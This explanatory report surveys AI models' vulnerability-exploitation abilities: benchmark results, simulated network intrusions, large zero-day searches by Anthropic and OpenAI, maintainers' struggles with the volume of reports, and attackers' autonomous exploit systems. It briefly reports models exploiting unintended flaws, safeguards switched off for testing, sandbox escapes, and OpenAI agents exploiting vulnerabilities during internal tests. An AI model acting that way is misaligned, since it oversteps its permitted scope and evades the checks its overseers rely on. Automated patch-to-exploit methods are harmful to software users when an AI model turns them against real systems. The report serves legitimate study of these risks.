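GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview at breaking in by any available route, capturing 210 flags compared with 226. However, 90 of GPT-5.5's captures and 69 of Mythos Preview's didn't count because the model had used a different flaw from the one supplied.

In most such cases, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was unexploitable and searched the rest of the program, sometimes by reading the source code and occasionally by fuzzing. Supplying a trigger is meant to remove the search for vulnerabilities from the test, but these agents did some searching anyway. But the programs were old versions, so the models may already have known of some of the other flaws.

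The score also depends on whether the judge can tell one flaw from another. Wang and colleagues had experts label 58 runs and compared their labels with those of two AI judges. The labels from a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the experts' on all 58 runs, while those from a judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the Claude judge reviewed Mythos Preview's runs, so its 157 successes may include a few that used the wrong flaw.

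### Time limits, early stopping and safeguards

The two-hour limit reduced the number of exploits Mythos Preview found. In a test with six hours per task, it kept finding new exploits until the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 found almost all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour. A short test would therefore have understated the difference between them.

All the models together, including the six-hour runs, exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Wang and colleagues didn't have a working exploit for every task, so some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the highest possible score is unknown. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. They may occasionally have been right, but stopping early helps to explain why Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor. Mythos Preview had an advantage here too, because it ran with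 a file of instructions that the other models didn't have.

Wang and colleagues tested the models with the companies' safety filters off. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before its first command. Its 120 successes therefore measure what it can do, but are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from it with a direct request. Even with the filters off, the models themselves refused some tasks. GPT-5.4 declined 36 for safety reasons, and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

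The tests also leave out much software. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android, and both benchmarks test V8 without the additional sandbox an attacker would face in a full browser. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on complete browsers and operating systems, which are harder than the tasks in either benchmark.

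### Whether the models remember the answers

Known vulnerabilities are convenient test cases, but a model's training data may include descriptions of them from public databases and the fixes that developers published. Complete exploits are less common, which limits how much a model could copy.

Some successes are hard to attribute to memory. The V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited in the case above became known in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote a highly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he had privately discussed the model's approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. As far as Lee knew, nobody had published the technique.

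A more systematic solution is to test models on events later than their training data. Anthropic did this with SCONE-bench, a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The updated version uses 12 contracts that attackers exploited after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training cutoff. Each model had up to eight tries to both find and exploit the flaw. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and it stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. However, flaws are easier to find in smart contracts than in a browser or a kernel because smart contracts are usually far smaller.

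### Simulated networks and task length

Taking over a company usually requires more than one exploit. The UK's AISI builds simulated networks in which an agent has to explore, gain access to one machine and move on to others. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's two newest models in the test completed it in every finished run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

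GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security staff were watching the network. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The result is still a large advance since April, but a real company might have noticed an intruder during those five hours.

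AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%, and how quickly that length doubles. Like METR, it measures length by the time a human expert needs. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and used 50% reliability for its headline result.

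| Estimate | Doubling time | Increase over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, published November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, since late 2024 (published February 2026) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI and Lyptus both found that progress had sped up, and both made their estimates before the largest jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than AISI's February trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and cautioned that its curve is not a forecast. Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours. Both groups' estimates cover many kinds of security task, so they don't give a doubling time for exploit writing.

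### Scores for the models of late 2026

A limited search found no ExploitGym, ExploitBench or CyberGym scores for the newly released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Zero Energy gives some indication of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability, but success there can depend as much on exploring a network and stealing passwords as on writing exploits. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

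AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model at security tasks at the time of testing. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, which put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured previously. Opus 4.6 scored low on ExploitGym, however, so matching it doesn't imply much skill at writing exploits.

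### Logic bugs, which detectors usually miss

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym deal mainly with memory errors, so they reveal little about logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without setting off a detector. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, tested four ways of using a language model to find such bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms theories about what might be wrong and tests them.
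- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove in ordinary prose that the code obeys its rules. A step that it can't prove may point to a bug.
- In assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for the rules, and a fuzzer looks for inputs that fail them.
- In symbolic execution, a program treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would break a rule.

The researchers used 21 historical bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression tool zstd. The model received the faulty source code without the fix. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that produced different results in the faulty and fixed versions. In the "blind" test, the model also had to work out which rule the code broke, while in the "informed" test, the researchers told it the rule.

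Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for Claude Mythos 5, with three runs per bug:

| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best because they make the most use of the model's ability to read code and infer what its author intended. Even symbolic execution's 13 successes came mostly from the model reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of those bugs. Fuzzing did badly even when the model knew the rule, which suggests that the fuzzing inputs rarely reached the unusual conditions that would break the rule.

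Knowing the rule roughly doubled the success of code review and more than doubled that of the proofs. So for Mythos 5, working out what the program should do was a larger obstacle than showing that it did something else. The success of the proofs is also somewhat relevant to transfer from mathematics, since looking for the step where a proof fails is a mathematical skill. But the study compared methods, not types of training, so it can't show where the model acquired that skill.

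The grading method could be useful for training because comparing the faulty and fixed versions provides an automatic verifier for old logic bugs, without a separate check for each one. It can't confirm a new bug, because no fixed version exists yet.

Newer models found more of the bugs through blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, adds that Opus 5.5 found 13 and that the newer models had memorized some of the old bugs, so part of the improvement may come from memorization.

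The models also found 316 bugs outside the set of 21 in old versions of the test projects. Memorization can't fully explain these discoveries. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of the bugs, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

Separate searches of current software found more serious problems. One bug in macOS let any local user gain full control of the machine. Apple has fixed it. Newer hardware memory protections would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't corrupt memory. Another bug, in the open-source security hardware Caliptra, let an attacker replace firmware after the system checked it but before loading it.

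Attempts at informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred errors in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. At least one, present since 2020, allowed privilege escalation. In the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, the model found several dozen violations of the language's safety rules. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one had been there for more than seven years. This bug let a program written entirely in Rust's supposedly safe subset read memory it had already released.

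## Searches for unknown vulnerabilities in real software

A model that finds a zero-day can't have memorized the solution, because nobody has published one. Searches of real software are therefore stronger evidence of skill than benchmarks built from old flaws. They are also harder, because the software may not contain a flaw to find.

Even when a flaw is unknown, a model may recognize it because it has read about hundreds of similar ones, much as a human expert would. Two searchers can also find the same flaw independently, so a zero-day may become public before anyone counts it. Companies count very different things in their published totals, from unchecked reports from a model to flaws with working exploits.

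### From Big Sleep to Claude Opus 4.6

Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, in 2024, as SC Media notes. That year DARPA also held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws. One target was a modified copy of the web server Nginx. According to *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024), the organizers rewrote its change history to remove clues, and afterwards published details of 14 flaws. A system had to demonstrate a flaw, using a memory-error detector's output as evidence, and then patch it without breaking the program's tests. Because the organizers already knew the flaws, this was closer to a benchmark than a search for zero-days.

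In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. An attacker could reach the flaw remotely. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* also describes a memory error in the same code that Heelan considered a good test for language models, because finding it means following several unusual paths through the login process. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in the main public catalogue.) He used no scaffold, so o3 could only read code and reason about it, and Heelan had to choose the code and check the answers himself.

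Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic put it in an isolated environment with debuggers, fuzzers and Python, but gave it no special instructions for finding flaws. It found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). People had to validate every one. Few exploits followed because Opus 4.6 could seldom write one without help.

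Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had similar success with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* recounts his 2026 talk at a security conference. The agent had found several memory errors in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit over a network, one of them 23 years old. Carlini told the audience he had never found such a flaw himself and that doing so is "very, very, very hard".

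### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model searched "without human intervention beyond an initial prompt", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), though people built the scaffold, chose the targets and dealt with the results.

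The oldest flaw Anthropic described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Mythos Preview found it during about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 each. The same runs found several dozen other flaws. If "several dozen" means about 40, each flaw cost roughly $500 to find. The cost of only the run that found the OpenBSD flaw would be misleading, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

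The OpenBSD flaw was the most serious one Mythos Preview found in that system, but it didn't give an attacker control of the machine. The model got further with other systems. It combined four flaws to break out of a web browser and the sandbox around it, and it gained root on Linux by exploiting errors that depended on the timing of events. It also wrote an exploit for the file server in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave full control to an attacker who hadn't logged in.

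Mythos Preview found a memory error in the software that runs a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The software is supposed to keep the two apart, but the error let a program inside the virtual machine write to memory outside it. The model got as far as a proof of concept but couldn't turn the error into a working exploit.

Other companies tested the model on their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tried it on more than 50 internal and open-source projects. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*, reports that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack and write code to prove the attack worked, which set it apart from the other models Cloudflare had tested. This affects how developers should rank repairs, because flaws that look harmless alone may be dangerous together.

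Okta, which sells login systems, reports in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) that its searches went best when human experts and AI agents worked together and learned from each other.

OpenAI also relied on people in a project it launched in June to find and fix flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that models still report many flaws that don't exist, so engineers reviewed every report by hand. The security company Trail of Bits did much of this work. Its engineers built a system that extracts the patterns behind publicly known vulnerabilities and searches other programs for the same mistakes. Several AI judges then assess each suspected flaw, and the system removes duplicates before an engineer sees the rest.

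Trail of Bits found the models especially good at finding new flaws that resemble published ones. This takes less originality than the word "zero-day" might suggest, but the results were useful. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes security improvements to the Python language's website, and says that the developers of aiohttp, a networking library, fixed the flaws reported to them almost immediately.

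### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest search with working exploits took place in October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the company's agents found 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, wrote a working exploit for each and drafted patches. Kovacs (2026) notes in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents used an unreleased cybersecurity model.

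Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the stages, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number of flaws or exploits at each one:

- Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth examining.
- Analyst agents studied those parts for faulty logic and produced 2,308 candidates.
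- Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to make each flaw happen. They reproduced 1,724.
- Exploit agents tried to gain root from the reproduced flaws, and wrote 1,169 working exploits. They also produced 291 demonstrations of leaks of information from the kernel.
- The system then drafted patches for people to review.

The virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its usual protections enabled, including randomized memory addresses. A successful exploit therefore had to defeat the defences that had stopped most of the kernel exploits in ExploitGym.

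Some of the 1,169 exploits attacked the same flaw. OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they needed, and reduced the total by 19%, to 948. Counting fixes is more reliable than grouping crashes, but it still takes judgement, because a developer could fix two related mistakes with one patch or two.

The run cost about $1.21 million at OpenAI's public prices, or $1,279 for each distinct exploitable flaw. That average includes spending on unsuccessful candidates, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output.

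OpenAI had done smaller searches earlier in the year. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits after scanning more than 30 million lines of kernel code. A run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol was much more productive, and allows a comparison of costs:

| | July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026, unreleased cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | About $1.21 million |
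| Cost per flaw | About $3,090 | $1,279 |

The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, even though Linux developers had been fixing the kernel for three more months. OpenAI attributes the increase to stronger models. The larger budget must account for part of it, but can't account for the cost per flaw falling by more than half.

OpenAI also examined 166 of the exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. It is withholding the details. If the experts are right, the model did more than apply published methods to new flaws.

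Many of the flaws soon became public, or perhaps already were. After ten days of running the system and analysing the results, 61 of the 948 had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion, a share that Fadilpašić (2026) puts at a third in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Radar Digital points out that these figures also reflect the Linux developers' own work, so OpenAI's reports may not have prompted all of that activity.

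Flaws that developers were already discussing when the model found them weren't strictly zero-days, and the totals don't show how many there were. But at most 403 flaws had been fixed, were about to be fixed, or were under discussion. At least 545, or 57%, were in none of these groups, so a model is very unlikely to have copied them from public sources.

OpenAI had sent the kernel's developers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious flaws. Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, but a proposed patch doesn't protect anyone until the developers accept it and users install it.

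The result shows rapid progress against the kernel's defences. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had exploited only 8 of 193 known kernel flaws with the defences on. The two success rates aren't comparable, because the October system could choose the flaws that looked most promising, while ExploitGym gave GPT-5.5 specific flaws to exploit. But 948 exploits are far too many to attribute to luck or to a few unusually weak parts of the kernel.

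The run is much weaker evidence that skill at code and mathematics carries over to exploitation by itself. OpenAI calls the system's model "our cyber model", which suggests the company specialized it for this work. The run fits the method claim better, although OpenAI's results don't separate the effect of security training from that of a better general model or a better pipeline.

### Five attack chains against browsers, phones and operating systems

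A week before OpenAI's report, Anthropic published five attacks by an unreleased research model on widely used software. An attack chain combines several steps, often exploiting a different flaw in each.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chrome | After one click by the user, the attacker's code runs outside the browser's sandbox |
| Safari | A working exploit chain that needs one click |
| Android | The attacker gets past the lock screen and copies files from a locked Pixel 9 phone |
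| Windows | The attacker puts a machine out of action over the network |
| Linux | The attacker takes control of a machine over the network, and the user doesn't have to do anything |

Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) adds that the model gained root on Linux. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) says that the Chrome attack combined four flaws and that nobody has confirmed that the exploits have been used in real attacks. All five exploit chains worked in laboratory tests, and developers have patched the flaws Anthropic reported, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

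The Chrome attack got past the outer sandbox that ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave out. Mythos Preview had already escaped from a browser in April. The later attacks extend the evidence to phones and to Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. But Anthropic chose which five to describe, and five successes can't show how often the model fails or what such an attack usually costs.

### What Project Glasswing's figures count

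Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, when it announced Mythos Preview. The project gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. By October its participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

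Outsiders can't check most of that number. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing what they found. The public argument is about the open-source projects that Anthropic searches itself. For those, Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual reports.

The security company VulnCheck made the main criticism on 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). (Maintainers look after open-source projects, often unpaid.) The ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic listed (0.6%) as fixed. Patrick Garrity, VulnCheck's researcher, called this "a staggering failure".

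The two numbers are too far apart in the process for that percentage to mean much. Four terms need separating. A candidate is a flaw that a model suspects. A confirmed flaw is one that a person or a test has shown to be real. An exploitable flaw is one that an attacker could use, and the best proof is a working exploit. A fixed flaw is one that the developers have repaired, though users may not have installed the repair yet. The two largest searches had reached very different points:

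| Stage | Anthropic's open-source search, 2 November | OpenAI's Linux run, after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 2,308 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | 1,724 |
| Exploited | – | 948 |
| Fixed | 629 | 61 |

The two columns also differ in how flaws were confirmed. OpenAI's agents reproduced each flaw on a running machine, while outside security firms reviewed Anthropic's findings. A flaw can count toward Anthropic's total even if no one has written an exploit for it.

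According to Cornelißen, the table has 629 fixes instead of 217 because Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers publish a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of the 629 have the ledger's "fixed" label.

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, so maintainers did not know about most of the 37,966 candidates and could not have fixed them. About 12% of the reported flaws had fixes. That share is still low, but many of the reports were new. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a September count of only 2,096 reported flaws, so more than half of the reports reached maintainers in the following two months or so.

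Garrity's comparison of the two counts does support part of his criticism, however:

| | September count | November count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |

Even if the ledger omits two-thirds of the fixes, 15 more in two months is very few, given that maintainers already had about 2,000 reports in September.

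Duplicates are another problem. The November ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, or 22.5% of the total. VulnCheck's figure of 4.4% is lower because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, most of which haven't reached the ledger. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will report it first. He describes a jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600, but the categories may not match. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the earlier ledger labeled those two "merged".

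VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to then. Attackers had used only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very dangerous. But the project exists to get flaws fixed before attackers find them, so a low number could equally mean that it is working. The count may also leave out flaws in partners' products whose CVEs don't mention Anthropic.

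### False positives

Anthropic reports that outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The reviewers had seen only 17% of all candidates, and if they started with the most convincing ones, the rate for the rest will be lower. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix as valid, so it doesn't measure how many reports were useful.

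The rate had been 91.4% in late August, when reviewers had confirmed 4,576 of 5,008 candidates. Between the two dates, confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 but reviewed candidates rose by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have changed its verdict on some older candidates or changed how it counts them. The increase in the rate therefore isn't good evidence that the model became more accurate.

Maintainers have had very different experiences. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May he spent hours checking five Mythos findings labelled "confirmed" and was left with one low-severity vulnerability. In November he reported on a larger set. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and that, of the 34 he discussed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low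 severity. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still awaiting assessment. Of the 25 that had been assessed, 76% were not vulnerabilities.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, had the opposite experience. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), which he wrote under a pseudonym, describes how he received 372 reports in one night, each with an input that reproduced the problem, and found no false positives. Earlier in the year he had used OpenAI's security tools on the same program and fixed everything they found, so the new reports described flaws that a rival system had missed.

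Differences between the programs probably explain part of the contrast. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, maintained mainly by one person as a hobby. It had already gone through fuzzing and other automated tests, but many bugs clearly remained. The two maintainers also seem to have answered different questions. Pancake asked whether each bug was real, and his list included inputs that only make the program use too much memory, whereas Stenberg asked whether each report described a vulnerability, meaning a bug that gives an attacker some advantage.

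Neither case directly contradicts the 94.2% figure, which describes findings that professional reviewers had examined. Both sets of reports came at least partly through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends the model's reports to maintainers who have signed up, without human review. Anthropic warns that some may be wrong. The results from curl are therefore a better guide to what a maintainer of mature software can expect from unreviewed reports.

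Severity ratings also cause friction. VulnCheck cites, and Cornelißen repeats, an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers consider its ratings too high. If nearly every flaw is rated as urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

Both sides have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small service that uses AI to find them. His service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes the high share to checking every finding and attaching proof before reporting it. From this small sample, it seems that maintainers will fix AI-found flaws when the reports are reliable and few.

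### The patching backlog

Human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step", is the main reason so few candidates have led to fixes. People reviewed about 6,000 candidates in the six months to October, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the 31,590 still waiting in November would take more than two and a half years even if the models found nothing new, and they were adding several thousand candidates a month. The low number of fixes is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the unreviewed candidates.

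OSS Scanner avoids the queue at Anthropic by leaving maintainers to verify the reports. By the time the service launched, nearly 5,000 unverified reports had gone to projects that asked for everything in bulk. Projects with enough people may prefer this, since they know their own code better than an outside reviewer does. Other projects are struggling with the number of reports they receive from all sources. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports.

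Confirmed flaws also have to be fixed. Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos, which pancake describes as about two months' work for more than 100 developers. He fixed about 200 of radare2's flaws in four days with the help of AI coding agents. His employer had given him a couple of weeks for the job, which few hobby maintainers can count on.

Anthropic had supplied a patch with each report, but pancake often had to rework the patches. Some fixed the symptom but not the cause, some ignored the way he had designed the program, and others missed similar mistakes nearby. A test can check that a patch stops a known input from causing a crash, but not that the patch is the right repair. Following up the reports also increased the number of findings from 372 to about 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program.

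The Linux kernel shows the same growth on a larger scale. Developers fixed about 500 CVEs per release up to version 6.19, around 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to TechSpot. AI tools caught most of the recent ones. OpenAI's 948 flaws alone would make up most of a recent release's total. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the new CVEs are mostly low priority and often lie in old or obscure driver code, so the rise is less alarming than it sounds.

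Delay matters more than it used to because attackers exploit vulnerabilities sooner. *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a talk by senior kernel maintainer Kroah-Hartman, reports that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. The negative figure means that, on average, exploitation begins before a fix is available. Kroah-Hartman concludes that the usual cycle of finding, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities, then installing the fixes, was designed for slower attackers.

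From January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its part of that cycle by giving maintainers 30 days to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws before it publishes the technical details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaws anyway. But a maintainer who receives several hundred reports at once could still have many unfixed flaws when the details are published, and attackers would no longer need to find them.

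## Use by attackers and the spread of the capability

Most known attacks involving AI use flaws that developers have already fixed but some users haven't yet patched. Attackers have also used AI on a zero-day, but the exploit in the first known case was much simpler than those that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models wrote in tests.

### The first known zero-day exploit developed with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an exploit that several cybercriminals planned to use against many targets at once. The exploit let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

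Google's analysts had the exploit, a Python program, and could confirm that the flaw was real. They inferred with "high confidence" that a language model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the program had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw. They didn't think the model was Google's own, Gemini.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google's analysts also point to the type of flaw, a logic bug in which the tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's security rule. Fuzzers usually miss such mistakes, while language models are increasingly good at finding them. But an experienced person reading the code could have found it too.

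Even if a model did all of the technical work, this exploit required far less of it than an attack on a browser, because the attacker did not have to control memory or escape a sandbox. The exploit also worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. People planned the campaign. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had also made errors that would probably have interfered with the attack.

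Government-backed groups were using models for similar work. Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Other attackers experimented with giving a coding agent a digest of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. Such a digest can supply some of the security knowledge that training on mathematics and ordinary code leaves out, without retraining the model.

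### An attack system that ran by itself

By September, attackers were giving agents longer tasks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes agents that broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details, all in under six hours. Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first one, a multi-agent system called exploit_agent that analysts had found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) explains that the system was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch and looked for the flaw that the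 patch had fixed. It then wrote an exploit and ran it automatically.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with programs for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which give an attacker remote control of a web server. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time."

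It is less clear how well the system worked. Some or all of the stolen data could have come from the conventional tools on the same server, and exploit_agent was a "pilot", according to a note in the configuration file. Google didn't disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

The AI's share of the work was nevertheless much larger than in the May case. People built the system and connected it to the models, but they didn't have to pick out each flaw, write the exploit or launch it. The system's task was easier than finding zero-days, because each patch showed roughly where the flaw was. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may prefer N-days because a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to study. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Newsweek that attackers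 mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

In August, details of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public after someone had used them as zero-days. Within a day, security researchers used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and in one of them the intruder gained control of the whole network's accounts within minutes. The security company GreyNoise believes that the attackers used language models to build their exploits, but this is an inference.

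Many attackers use open-source agents designed for penetration testing instead of building their own systems. These agents can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics depending on how the target responds. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Google's analysts saw another agent used in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector.

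Models also produce many exploits that don't work. Markovic reports that sorting through them takes time defenders need for the ones that do.

Some incidents don't start with an attacker at all, since OpenAI has disclosed that its own agents exploited vulnerabilities during internal tests.

### What investigators can and can't see

Google's analysts could examine exploit_agent in detail because its operator failed to secure a server. A more careful operator might have run the same system unnoticed for months, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers. They may also over-represent tools that are easy to spot. The analysts say current attack agents "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch, and expect later ones to be harder to detect.

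A Google expert quoted in Insurance Business' *Google warns* called the May case "the tip of the iceberg" and said that other AI-developed zero-days were probably in circulation. That is plausible, but nobody can count undetected attacks. Google also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

Traces of AI in an exploit's code are unreliable evidence of the AI's role. An attacker can hide its part by deleting the comments. Many programmers also now use AI for ordinary work, so its traces don't establish that the attacker needed it.

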